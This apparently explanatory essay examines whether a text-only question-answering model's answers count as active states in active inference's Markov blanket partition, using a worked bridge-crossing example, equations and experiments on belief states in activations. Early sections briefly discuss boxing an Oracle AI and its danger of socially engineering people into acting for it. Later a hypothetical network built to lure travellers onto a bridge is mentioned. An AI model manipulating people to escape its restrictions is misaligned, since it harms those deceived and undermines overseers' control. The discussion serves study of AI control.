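# Whether the answers of a question-answering AI model are active states under active inference

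## Question-answering models and the basics of active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, mainly in the work of Karl Friston. Its central claim is that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between what a system predicts and what it senses. The theory also divides a system and its surroundings into internal states, external states, and sensory and active states at the boundary, through which inside and outside influence each other. Brains and cells are the usual examples. Researchers have since tried the same division on large language models, and they disagree about which kind of state a model's answers are.

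The disagreement is easiest to see in a model that can only answer questions. Suppose a traveller asks such a model about the road ahead, and it writes "the bridge is open". The traveller reads this and crosses, which they would not have done without the answer. One may say that the model acted on the world through the traveller, or that only the traveller acted, after getting information as they might from a signpost.

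### Models that only answer

A question-answering model is an AI model that receives text and returns text, with no tools and no other way to affect the world. Safety researchers discussed such systems well before today's language models, calling them Oracle AI. *Oracle AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers worried that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to the wrong goals, and nobody knew how to specify the right ones. Restricting the system to answering questions was meant to at least take away its means of pursuing those goals. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. One danger is social engineering, in which the oracle talks people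 into doing what it cannot do itself.

The two texts define an oracle differently, which bears on whether its answers are active states. *Thinking inside the box* says an oracle does not act in the world except by answering questions, which makes an answer a narrow sort of act. The LessWrong entry says an oracle has no ability to act in the world at all, so an answer must be something other than an act.

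Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how goal-directed a system is, how intelligent it is, and what affordances it has, which are the range of actions open to it. In their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but unable to move, has zero affordances, however intelligent they are. An AI sealed inside a computer has slightly more than zero, because it still exchanges words with its operators. Taking away a model's tools therefore greatly reduces its affordances but does not eliminate them.

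*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent form of the oracle idea. Its Predictor estimates how probable statements are, given a body of evidence. Older proposals tried to contain a finished superintelligence. This one trains the Predictor without ever using the effects of a released prediction as a reward, so the system should be unlikely to develop preferences about those effects. The design depends on the distinction between honestly predicting what actions will cause and choosing predictions in order to cause something. If a user needs agency, it is added in separate code around the Predictor, where people can inspect it.

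As of 2026, many deployed models also use tools to search the web, run code and operate other software. The text-only model is a limiting case, and other people can reverse that design choice. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a user can turn a non-agentic question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to reach a goal, carrying out its advice and telling it what happened.

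### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. Training on a huge body of text adjusts the weights until the function predicts well how a text continues. Further training, often with human ratings of the answers, makes the model more useful to talk to. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the model.

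The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window holds the text it reads when it produces the next token: the developer's instructions, the user's question and the conversation so far. From this text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the" it might give 60 percent to "mat" and 10 percent to "sofa". The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context window and runs the model again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer, or reaches a length limit. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

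P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

No factor in the product refers to what a reader will do with the answer. Readers can still influence answers indirectly, because training on human ratings adjusts the model's weights by rewarding answers for their effect on raters.

Each token of the answer becomes input for the next. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences, which psychiatrists call a delusion of control. The answer's later effects in the world are much less likely to reach the model. In the bridge example, the model receives information about the crossing only if the traveller writes again in the same conversation or a record of it enters later training. The paper estimated that new generations of a model were about a year apart, and noted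 that the effects of a model's outputs mostly did not reach the next round.

### Prediction, error and action

In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Predictive Minds*, used a cup of tea to explain active inference to the host, Daniel Filan. Under active inference, the brain has a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes (a cup on the desk) produce observations (a pattern of light on the retina). Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, divide such a model into a prior, which gives the probability of each hidden cause before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which links causes to observations. The brain constantly uses the model to predict its own sensory input, and the prediction error, the difference between predicted and actual input, travels inwards. In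 the older picture of the brain, light strikes the eye and signals travel inwards, layer by layer, until something like a representation of a cup comes out.

If the brain predicts that the hand is holding a cup but sensory input indicates that the hand is empty, the brain can remove the error in two ways. It can change the prediction, which is called perception, or keep the prediction and move the arm until the input fits, which is called action.

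Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, proposed that the brain's motor areas send the spinal cord predictions of what the body will feel, rather than commands to the muscles. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe how these predictions produce movement. Nerve fibres signal a muscle's length, and how fast it is changing, to the spinal cord, which compares these signals with the prediction. Any discrepancy drives a motor neuron, and the muscle contracts, changing its length until the signals match the prediction. The confidence of the prediction sets the strength of the response. Nothing in this loop represents a goal separately, because the preferred state is the predicted state.

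Filan still worried that a theory with only predictions seems to lose the difference between beliefs, which are supposed to change to fit the world, and desires, which are supposed to change the world. If the brain predicts a visual field with a cup in it, looking at a picture of a cup should fulfill the prediction. Kulveit answered that the brain can condition on a future state, such as the hand holding the cup, and infer what the muscles are most likely doing now. Including the feel of a grip in the prediction resolves part of Filan's worry, because a picture can't supply it. But this doesn't explain why the brain keeps the prediction instead of giving it up.

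The theory needs fixed priors for that. These are predictions that do not change with evidence, so they work as preferences. Kulveit's example is body temperature. If the body cools and the brain simply revises its prediction downwards, the error disappears and the person freezes to death. Evolution has fixed this prediction, so the error persists until shivering or a sweater brings the temperature back up. Kulveit thinks the name is very unfortunate, since a prior is normally a starting belief that is revised as evidence comes in. Pezzulo and colleagues describe innate drives as highly precise priors, where precision is the inverse of a distribution's variance. The more precise the prior, the less a given piece of evidence shifts it.

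Preferences need not all be innate. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* distinguishes goals that change with circumstances from those tied to survival, which are probably hardwired. Kulveit adds that learned beliefs can act as goals. For example, someone used to wearing a jacket in the cold predicts having one on outdoors, and so picks it up on the way out. He says a system with no such priors would by default just try to make its environment more predictable.

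### Variational free energy

The mathematical version replaces prediction error with a more general quantity. Surprise, in the technical sense, is −ln p(s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the generative model gives to a sensory state s. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible hidden cause, which is usually out of reach. Variational free energy, F, is an upper bound on surprise that a system can compute from its generative model and its current beliefs. One way of writing it brings out its parts:

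F = −ln p(s) + D[q(h) ‖ p(h | s)]

Here q(h) is the system's current belief about the hidden causes h, and p(h | s) is the belief Bayes' rule would give it after it senses s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than surprise. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) identifies perception with reducing the divergence and action with reducing the surprise.

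Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the brain assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to "the hand holds the cup". A hand that holds the cup feels pressure 95 percent of the time, and an empty hand feels none 95 percent of the time. The hand currently feels no pressure. Under the brain's model, that observation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, so surprise is 1.97, and free energy is 2.70 while the belief stays at 0.9. Changing the belief to the Bayesian value of 0.32 lowers free energy to 1.97, its minimum for this observation. If instead the belief stays at 0.9 and the hand closes round the cup, the brain senses pressure, which had a probability of 0.86 under the model, and free energy drops to 0.35. A fixed prior rules out changing the belief, so only the movement can lower free energy.

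Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists now largely accept that the brain predicts its input, but that the idea that the same machinery governs action is more controversial. He was also unsure about the theory's most ambitious extension, the free energy principle. This is a mathematical claim that any system with a suitable boundary can be described as inferring what lies outside it.

### Inside, outside and the boundary

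This boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside once those states are known. Someone who knew all the blanket's states would learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside.

A living cell is the standard example. Its internal states are the chemistry inside it, and its external states are the surrounding fluid and everything beyond. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, the blanket consists of receptors on the cell's membrane and actin filaments, which are protein strands in the cell's inner skeleton. The receptors are sensory states because molecules outside the cell can change them directly but the chemistry inside cannot. The filaments are active states because the chemistry inside can change them directly but the surroundings cannot. This simplifies real cells but makes the role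 of each kind of state clear. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* compares an animal's sensory states to its smell or sight receptors and its active states to its muscles.

In the bridge example, the natural assignment treats the traveller's question as a sensory state, the network's computation as internal states, the answer as an active state and the traveller as an external state. The context window complicates this. A commenter on *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, a forum post about language models, observed that a model writes directly into the space it also reads from, whereas actions usually change what a system observes by first changing its environment. Once the software appends a token to the context, that token is part of the model's input and so would be a sensory state. But internal states are not supposed to influence sensory states directly.

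### Active states and agents

Even if the answer is an active state, the model is not necessarily an agent. Whether a state is active depends on which other states can influence it directly, while calling a system an agent usually implies that it has a purpose. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) defines an agent as an entity distinct from its environment "that perceives and acts with purpose", and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues likewise speak of acting to achieve goals.

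Kirchhoff and colleagues' formulation of active inference applies even to coupled pendulums, which hardly anyone would call autonomous. They therefore distinguish "mere" active inference, which covers pendulums, from "adaptive" active inference, in which an organism can adjust how its senses and movements connect it to its surroundings. Conversely, a locked-in patient has goals and a working mind but cannot move to pursue them.

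*Predictive Minds* answers yes to the question about active states and gives a qualified yes to the one about agents, but someone can accept the first answer and reject the second. On that view, the sentence about the bridge was how the network's internal states influenced where the traveller went, but nothing in the network was aiming to get anyone across.

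## When a state counts as active: the formal definition applied to one answer

Whether the sentence "the bridge is open" is an active state depends on what can influence it directly and what it can influence in turn. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, give the definition as four equations, one for each kind of state. They treat the world as a collection of variables that change continuously over time. With η for external states, s for sensory states, a for active states and μ for internal states, the equations are:

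dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η

ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s

da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a

dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ

The left-hand sides are rates of change. Each f is a flow, the part of the change that the current states determine. Each ω is a random fluctuation, independent of the other three. The definition depends on which states are missing from the brackets. Internal states do not appear in the flows of external and sensory states, so they cannot change those states directly. External states do not appear in the flows of active and internal states, so they cannot change those states directly.

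In this notation, the brackets list the variables that may influence a state, though a function of three variables can ignore one of them. The flows of active and internal states have the same variables in their brackets. The two kinds of state differ because the flows of the outside world may depend on active states but not on internal ones.

The caption to the paper's diagram of this partition gives a different rule, that external states can influence only themselves and active states. Under that rule, the traveller could write the model's answer but could not ask it a question. In the equations and the main text, external states influence sensory states instead of active states. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) and *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* also rule out any direct influence of external states on active states, so the caption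 is almost certainly a mistake.

### Why the blanket separates inside from outside

The missing letters are enough to show that inside and outside are independent given the blanket. Take a complete history, or path, of all the states over some period. At each moment the flows give the expected change, and the fluctuation is whatever remains of the actual change. Small fluctuations are more probable than large ones, so a path is probable to the extent that the leftovers are small. Because the four kinds of fluctuation are independent, the probability of the whole path is proportional to a product of four factors, each with the same letters as its flow:

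p(η, s, a, μ) ∝ g_η(η, s, a) × g_s(η, s, a) × g_a(s, a, μ) × g_μ(s, a, μ)

Now fix the paths of s and a. The first two factors then vary only with η and the other two only with μ. No factor contains both, so the probability splits:

p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) × p(μ | s, a)

Inside and outside are therefore independent given the blanket's full history, as a Markov blanket requires. The argument assumes that inside and outside were not already correlated at the start, which matters for a trained model. The condition "given the blanket" is also essential because, as Friston and colleagues point out, if inside and outside were independent without it, they would simply be two separate systems.

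The independence in the last equation still holds if η and μ are swapped, so one cannot tell from the statistics alone which blanket states are active. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) criticises definitions that rely only on independence because they don't fix the direction of the loop between a system and its environment. To call the answer active, one also has to know that the model, not the traveller, writes it.

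### Particles, active and inert

Friston and colleagues call a system with such a boundary a particle if it has at least one internal state and its internal paths of least action parameterise a probability distribution over external paths, given the blanket. A path of least action is the most likely path, which a system follows when the fluctuations are zero. To parameterise a distribution is to supply the numbers that determine it, as a mean and a variance determine a bell curve. The inside of a particle must therefore correspond to a belief about the outside, in the weak sense in which any such set of numbers is a belief.

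An active particle has at least one active state, and an inert particle has none. The difference matters in the paper because nobody could ever observe inference in an inert particle. Internal states cannot influence sensory states, so without active states nothing that happens inside affects the boundary. An inert particle that tracked its surroundings perfectly would look the same from outside as one that didn't track them at all. The paper's example is the interior of a black hole. Friston and colleagues therefore allow claims about inference only for active particles, so that the free energy principle doesn't imply that everything has a mind. Even for active particles, they hold, one can say only that the internal states look as if they are inferring something.

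On this account, a language model that read the traveller's question and carried out its computation but never output a token would be inert. Outputting the answer would make it an active particle, if it is a particle at all.

### From continuous change to tokens

The four equations describe quantities that change smoothly, but a language model moves in steps, from one token of a finite vocabulary to the next. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, observes that a physicist would naturally describe an organism's world with continuous random dynamics, while an engineer building an AI system would assume separate states and time steps, which need much simpler mathematics.

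The partition survives the change. Rosas and colleagues, who complain that the continuous version is hard to extend to discrete systems, write a version in which each state at one step depends on the states at the step before, with the same letters missing from the same brackets. For tokens, which software draws at random, it is convenient to replace each flow and its fluctuation with a conditional probability. If a prime marks the next time step, the rule becomes:

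p(η′, s′, a′, μ′ | η, s, a, μ) = p(η′ | η, s, a) × p(s′ | η, s, a) × p(a′ | s, a, μ) × p(μ′ | s, a, μ)

The probability of a path is the product of this expression over all the steps, and the earlier argument about fixing s and a still holds.

The traveller and the model are independent given the history of their exchange, but not in general given only the present moment. Suppose the traveller named the bridge ten messages ago. The traveller still remembers the name, and the model still has it in its context window, but the token now passing between them may be "the". Given only that token, the two sides would remain strongly correlated. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that there is rarely reason to expect independence given only the present sensory and active states, while independence given their whole history needs only mild assumptions. Rosas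 and colleagues add that requiring independence given only the present would rule out old memories, which a system keeps although no current sensation causes them and no current action follows from them. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, also states the independence over entire paths, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) applies its blanket to paths rather than to a long-run distribution of states.

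A language model is unusual here because its context window is a written record of the exchange. Fixing the window's contents at one moment therefore nearly fixes the history, except for anything that has dropped out of the window or that someone has altered.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Beliefs in feedback* that when two systems interact, each one's actions are the other's perceptions, and that writing this loop in discrete time steps requires choosing which system acts first. In the bridge example, the chat software sets this order. The traveller asks, the model answers, and the traveller then crosses or stays.

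### The bridge example in numbers

Let m be the result of the network's computation, which is either "open" or "closed". Someone who knows the question but has not seen the computation gives "open" a probability of 0.8. The answer a matches m with probability 0.95. The traveller crosses with probability 0.9 after reading "open" and 0.1 after reading "closed". The numbers are invented, and they leave out everything else that might sway a traveller. There are four combinations:

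| Computation m | Answer a | Probability of the pair | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| open | closed | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| closed | open | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| closed | closed | 0.19 | 0.1 |

The model answers "open" with probability 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77. The traveller therefore crosses with probability 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.716.

The computation strongly affects whether the traveller crosses. If m is "open", the probability of crossing is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If m is "closed", it is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. But all of this influence passes through the answer. The probability of crossing is 0.9 when a is "open" and 0.1 when a is "closed", whatever the value of m.

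The independence that the blanket requires also holds in the other direction. For an observer who has not read the answer, seeing the traveller cross raises the probability that m was "open" from 0.8 to 0.96. For an observer who has already read the answer "open", that probability is 0.99, and seeing the traveller cross does not change it.

The answer a is an active state because the network's output sets it and the traveller does not directly influence it. The traveller can influence it only through the question, which is a sensory state, and the equations permit this because s appears in the flow of a. The table does not show that the answer is active, since the same probabilities would fit a chain running backwards, in which the traveller's movements determine a written report and the report determines a computation.

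The answer's reliability does not affect its classification. If a matched m only half the time, the traveller would cross with probability 0.5 whichever way the computation came out. The variables in the brackets would still satisfy the definition, but the observability argument for active particles would lose its force, because the answer would carry no information about the computation behind the boundary.

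### An answer that nobody reads

Suppose the model writes "the bridge is open" after the traveller has closed the window. The answer doesn't affect the crossing, and none of its effects return to the model, but it still meets the definition. The equations allow the flow of external states to depend on a, but they don't require it to do so on any given occasion, or consequences to return to the model.

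An answer that went unread still belongs to a channel that can influence the outside. A flow is a general rule that covers every state the traveller might be in. One function can therefore include both the case where the traveller is looking at the screen and their behaviour depends on the text, and the case where they have walked off and it doesn't. Output sent to a disconnected port can't influence the outside, because the flow wouldn't depend on it in any state of the outside world. Such output could still sit in the blanket without breaking a rule, but it could equally count as an internal state, since the brackets for active and internal states are identical and this output influences nothing outside.

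Some definitions would exclude an answer that nobody outside could respond to. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* notes that part of the literature reserves the term Markov boundary for the smallest set of states that separates inside from outside, and that set doesn't need such an answer. The causal blanket, an alternative proposed by Rosas and colleagues, is similarly minimal. It takes two interacting processes and groups together all the histories of one that lead to the same predictions about the other. These groups are the values of the active variable, so it records only the internal differences that change predictions about the outside. If the traveller reacts identically to "yes, it's open" and "the bridge is open", those two answers count as the same value. If no traveller ever reads any answer, every history falls into one group and the active variable is constant.

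The causal blanket also provides a measure, transfer entropy, which is the information that one process's past adds to a prediction of another's next step, beyond what the other's own past supplies. In the bridge example it is about 0.39 bits, all carried by the answer, and it would be zero if no answer ever had a reader. Someone who thinks an action must have an effect will prefer the causal blanket here. Friston and colleagues' definition is more permissive because it classifies a state by its position in a structure of possible influences, even if the state has no actual effect.

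### An answer that the user can rewrite

Some interfaces let a user edit the model's earlier answers before the conversation continues. The traveller could replace "open" with "closed" and send the altered conversation back. If a means "the text of the answer as it stands in the context window", external states can now influence a directly. Its flow would then have to depend on η, so a would not meet the definition of an active state.

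This affects more than how the text is classified, because the blanket no longer makes the inside and outside conditionally independent. Suppose that with probability 0.1, whatever the model wrote, the traveller makes sure the text reads "closed". If an observer sees "closed" in the window and then learns that m was "open", the probability that the traveller interfered is 0.69, since the network would rarely have produced that text by itself. If m was "closed", the probability is 0.10. So even when the observer has seen the text, learning the internal state m still changes what the observer should believe about the outside.

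Splitting the variable in two solves the problem. Let a be the answer the software drew from the model's output, and let c be the text now in the window. The traveller can alter c but not a, so c is sensory and a is active. If a was "open" and c is "closed", the probability that the traveller intervened is 1. If both are "closed", it is 0.1. Neither probability depends on m, so the separation holds again.

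The split also solves the problem of a model that writes into the same space it reads from. Internal states may not influence sensory states directly, but active states may, since the active states a appear in the equation for the flow of the sensory states s. Each token is an active state at the moment the software draws it, and its copy in the context window is a sensory state. The computation therefore affects the window through an active state, which the equations allow, even though the copying takes only an instant and there is no environment in the ordinary sense in between.

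Another option is to keep a single variable and index it by time, so that the text is active at the step when the model produces it and sensory at later steps, when the user can affect it. This suits the discrete version well enough but fits the original equations less well, because Friston and colleagues assume that the flows stay the same over the period they describe, and here the variable switches from active to sensory partway through. Either repair works, but both give up the idea that "the answer" is one thing with one label, and only the answer as emitted passes the test for an active state.

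### What the internal states are

So far m has stood for everything inside the model. In a real network, μ could be any of several things. The weights are a poor candidate because they stay fixed while the model answers, whereas a belief should change with what the system senses. Friston and colleagues separate fast inference about states from the slow learning of parameters, and treat the parameters of the flow as fixed over the short periods they analyse. Under that scheme, the weights are part of the rule f_μ, not of the states it governs.

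The activations, the numbers the network computes layer by layer as it processes the text, do change. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, they run mainly through the residual stream, which *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes as carrying all the working memory. Each layer reads from the stream at a token's position and adds its result.

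The software usually also stores some of these results so that it need not recompute them for every new token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains how the network uses earlier positions. The network writes information at one token, and attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, retrieves it at a later token, many layers on. The stored results are therefore the part of the model's inside that lasts from token to token. The software can discard them and rebuild them from the text, which takes longer but changes the model's answers only through rounding. It would be strange if the model gained or lost its internal states whenever an engineer changed that setting, so the safest choice is to count activations as internal states whether the software stores or recomputes them.

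The definition requires internal states that vary with the blanket, but it does not require the system to be any different after the conversation. A deployed model's activations can therefore count as internal states even though its weights are frozen. The objection that a frozen model has no internal states, and so is not a particle and cannot be made an active one by its answers, confuses the weights with the activations.

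A better version of the objection grants that the activations vary but denies that they vary independently of the text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that the activations at a given position depend only on the text up to that position. With the weights fixed, that text determines them completely. The 0.8 in the bridge example therefore describes the uncertainty of an observer who has not run the computation, not chance inside the network. The 0.05 probability of a mismatch can be real chance, because software draws the token at random. But a deterministic system can still be a particle. Friston and colleagues' argument uses a deterministic mapping from each blanket path to the most likely internal path, and they explicitly include systems whose fluctuations are negligible. A network whose activations are a function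 of the text satisfies the independence condition almost trivially, since nothing about the activations remains to be learned once the text and the weights are known.

The clause about the weights matters because the training data may have included news about this bridge. The weights would then carry information about the outside world from before the conversation, and an observer who doesn't know the weights could learn something about the bridge from m even after reading the question and the answer. Counting the training data as part of the sensory history, or treating the weights as a known part of the rule, can restore independence. Treating the weights as a second set of internal states, with a history that starts at the first message, would leave the inside and outside correlated from the start.

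The remaining requirement is that internal states parameterise a distribution over external states. A language model's output probabilities do not show that it meets this requirement, because they are probabilities of tokens, and tokens lie on the boundary. A system can predict the next word without any of its internal states corresponding to a distribution over external states such as the condition of the bridge or the traveller's plans.

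Balcells and colleagues ran an experiment that can distinguish these. They gave six openly available language models long sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, which are simple processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The language models saw only the letters. At every point, Bayes' rule gives the correct distribution over the hidden states, which the researchers call the belief state. For 40 processes, with sequences of 20,000 letters, they fitted a linear map from the language models' activations to the belief states and tested it on held-out positions. At the best layer, the map accounted for between 83 and 99 percent of the variation in the belief states. When they shuffled the belief states before fitting, it accounted for almost none.

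That result alone would not be conclusive, because in some processes the belief state can be worked out from the correct next-letter probabilities. In two of the four families of processes, however, the activations contained information about the hidden states that was missing from those probabilities. The researchers then changed the activations to encode a different belief, and the model's predictions moved towards what that belief implied. Injecting a random belief did not have this effect. The researchers concede that the activations might represent some other feature from which the belief state can be recovered, and they could not establish whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next token.

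Letters generated by an artificial process differ greatly from conversation. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a somewhat closer case, in which a hidden variable moves among eight states while a steered "teacher" model produces the text. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs from the activations of a second model trained only on that text. Ehrlich and colleagues trained small transformers on the joint behaviour of two interacting artificial agents and found a separate set of directions in the activations for the belief about each agent. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98 percent of the way to the new target, although such steering worked less well for some other processes. However, these transformers only observed the interaction.

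The evidence makes it reasonable to think that a language model's internal states can encode distributions over the hidden causes of its text. None of the experiments tested for a belief about what a reader will do with an answer, but the definition doesn't require one. It requires only that different blanket paths lead to different most-likely internal paths. Each internal path can then stand for the corresponding distribution over the outside, and Friston and colleagues expect many systems to allow such a mapping. They also say that internal dynamics are unmeasurable by construction. This is compatible with experiments that read activations directly if the measurement is treated as a new output, because recording the activations gives the internal states another way to influence the outside.

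If a model failed this requirement, it would not be a particle and so could not be an active particle. Its answer would still occupy the active position in the four equations, because they describe only which states can influence which others.

### A thermometer's dial

A dial thermometer passes the same test. A metal strip inside it curls as the temperature changes and turns a pointer. The temperature of the casing is a sensory state, the curl of the strip is an internal state, and the position of the pointer is an active state, because the strip moves it and the room does not. The room is external, and so is the person who reads the dial and decides to put on a coat. Given the history of the casing's temperature and the pointer's position, knowing the curl of the strip would not help predict whether the person puts on a coat.

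The thermometer closely matches the language model. Its calibration stays fixed during use, as the weights do, while the curl changes from moment to moment, as the activations do. If the thermometer is accurate to about a degree, a curl corresponding to 18 degrees parameterises a bell curve over room temperatures, centred on 18 and about a degree wide. The thermometer is therefore a particle, and its pointer makes it an active one. The editing problem also applies to the thermometer. If someone opens the glass and pushes the pointer, that is an outside influence on it, and one must then distinguish where the strip put the pointer from where it is now.

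A real thermometer fits the definition only approximately, because internal states should not affect sensory ones and the strip slightly warms the casing. That isn't a reason to exclude it, since real cells also fit only approximately. The language model fits better than either, because software can enforce a one-way flow of information more strictly than metal or a membrane can.

The thermometer example shows that little follows from the answer being an active state, though it does not show that the answer isn't one. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes a related complaint about the thermostat, which does more than a thermometer because it also controls a heater. Its metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on the heater when it passes a set point. One can describe this as active inference, but it is easier to understand as a feedback control system.

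Proponents of the theory mostly agree that the partition by itself is not enough for agency. In Kirchhoff and colleagues' example of coupled pendulums, the blanket is the beam from which the pendulums hang. They think a living thing, unlike a pendulum, can select among actions by predicting their outcomes. Friston and colleagues hold that only "strange" particles, whose active states influence internal states only through the senses, appear to have agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which uses Markov blankets in a theory of agency, explicitly states that having a blanket does not imply being alive, autonomous or an agent.

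Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, adopts the common view that agents are things that act, perceive and pursue goals. He formally defines action and perception for systems that move in discrete steps, but not the pursuit of goals. The four equations also leave out goals. A network built to lure travellers onto the bridge could produce the same table of probabilities as one built to report the bridge's condition.

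## The case that answers are active states

Kulveit and colleagues propose that a language model's outputs are the "action states" of a Markov blanket, which is their name for active states. They argue from the outputs' effects on the world, without going through the four equations. Pezzulo and other active inference researchers had suggested that language models are inherently passive, and that this makes them fundamentally different from living things. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is mostly one of degree. In their view, a language model can act even without limbs or motors, because its predictions affect the world.

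In their terms, each token a model writes to a user is a micro-action. A single token rarely changes much, but the tokens from all conversations together do, and some of the changes later appear in public text on the internet. That text can become training data, which they treat as the model's sensory states. In the bridge example, the sensory state was the traveller's question. The two assignments differ on what the model perceives and over what period, but both put the answer on the output side of the blanket.

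The argument goes back to an earlier forum post, in which most of the ideas were Kulveit's. The post was addressed to readers who thought of language models as simulators, which imitate whatever produces text and do not themselves act on the world. It argued that a model such as GPT does have an actuator, because its environment is roughly the text of the internet, which it can change. Kulveit considered this close to obvious. The post treated whole conversations as micro-actions, while the later paper treats each token as an action. Tokens fit the partition better, since each drawn token is an active state.

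Under the four equations, a state either is active or isn't, but the outside can depend on it to varying degrees. For the bridge answer, this dependence came to 0.39 bits of transfer entropy. A model could therefore have active states and still be nearly passive in the everyday sense, because hardly anyone reads what it writes.

Having effects also isn't enough to make a state active. Rain affects whether the traveller crosses, but it isn't part of the model's boundary. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning researchers already study some of the same effects under other names, such as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is about, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. Researchers can measure such effects without calling them actions. To call an answer an active state, one also has to show that the model's internal states shape it and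 that nothing outside the model alters it directly. Kulveit and colleagues don't check this, but the answer as the software emits it meets both conditions.

### Four pathways

The paper lists four pathways by which a model's text reaches the world:

1. Web pages include text that the model wrote.
2. People ask the model for a plan and carry it out.
3. Other software takes the model's text as input.
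4. People pick up concepts from the model, and this changes how they think about things.

The paper doesn't rank the pathways, but some are more relevant to a question-answering model than others. Connecting the output to other software amounts to giving the model a tool, so the third pathway doesn't apply to a model that only answers questions. The first requires someone to publish the text, since the model cannot post anything itself. The remaining pathways all begin with a reader, and the most direct case is people carrying out plans. The traveller at the bridge is a small example, because they already had a plan and the answer settled one step of it.

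The fourth pathway is harder to observe because its effects are diffuse. The forum post's example was education, where heavy use of one model might lead people to adopt much the same concepts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence of an effect beyond whether someone follows a particular suggestion. The study had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a language model on five consecutive days, and found that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek advice from other humans.

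### Acting without a body

An obvious objection is that acting requires a body. *Transforming Agency* (2024) points out that ChatGPT has no physical sensors, and no motor actuators that change its relationship with its environment and so change what it senses. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, calls dialogue models disembodied because they have no single body, located in space, through which they continuously perceive and act on a lasting world shared with other embodied agents.

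Kulveit and colleagues respond to this objection with a distinction from Simon McGregor's 2023 conference paper on whether ChatGPT is really disembodied. "Embodied" can mean that a system has a tangible body, or that it is physically situated, which requires only that it interacts physically with some part of the universe. A language model lacks a tangible body but is physically situated, because it runs on hardware that draws power and its output lights pixels on the traveller's screen.

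Without this distinction, a critic could grant every effect in the list of pathways and still deny that the model acts, on the grounds that nothing without a body can act. Once the two meanings are separated, the lack of a tangible body no longer settles the matter, because the definition of an active state depends only on influence and the equations have no term for a body. *Glamour muscles* (2023) makes a similar argument about machines in general. It argues that different actions have different effects, and therefore different uses, in all technology, and that this is not a special contribution of embodiment. For example, turning a wheel and classifying an image are useful in different circumstances, as are a robot and a language model.

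However, being physically situated is a very weak condition, since a stone meets it, and so does the thermometer with its dial. McGregor's distinction removes an objection but gives no positive reason to call an output an action. It also leaves half of the complaint in *Transforming Agency* unanswered, because the requirement that an actuator bring about further sensory changes is about whether outputs affect later inputs, not whether the system has a body.

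The model's active state has to be the text, and the traveller, including their legs, is part of the outside world that the text affects. The Donders blog's *But aren't the Chatbots already embodied?* makes a more ambitious claim, that chatbots may lack bodies but "act through ours". This doesn't fit the partition, because if the traveller's legs were the model's active states, nothing external could influence them directly, and the traveller's own intentions obviously do.

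### A person in between

In the bridge example, the answer affects the crossing only through a human. Kulveit and colleagues assume this doesn't matter, and there are two good reasons to agree.

One argument is that every action works through intermediaries. When someone picks up a cup, the brain acts through the spinal cord and muscles. A driver who brakes also relies on a pedal, hydraulic fluid and friction. The equations allow for this because they let active states influence external states without limiting how many further steps follow. The crossing is a later change in the external states.

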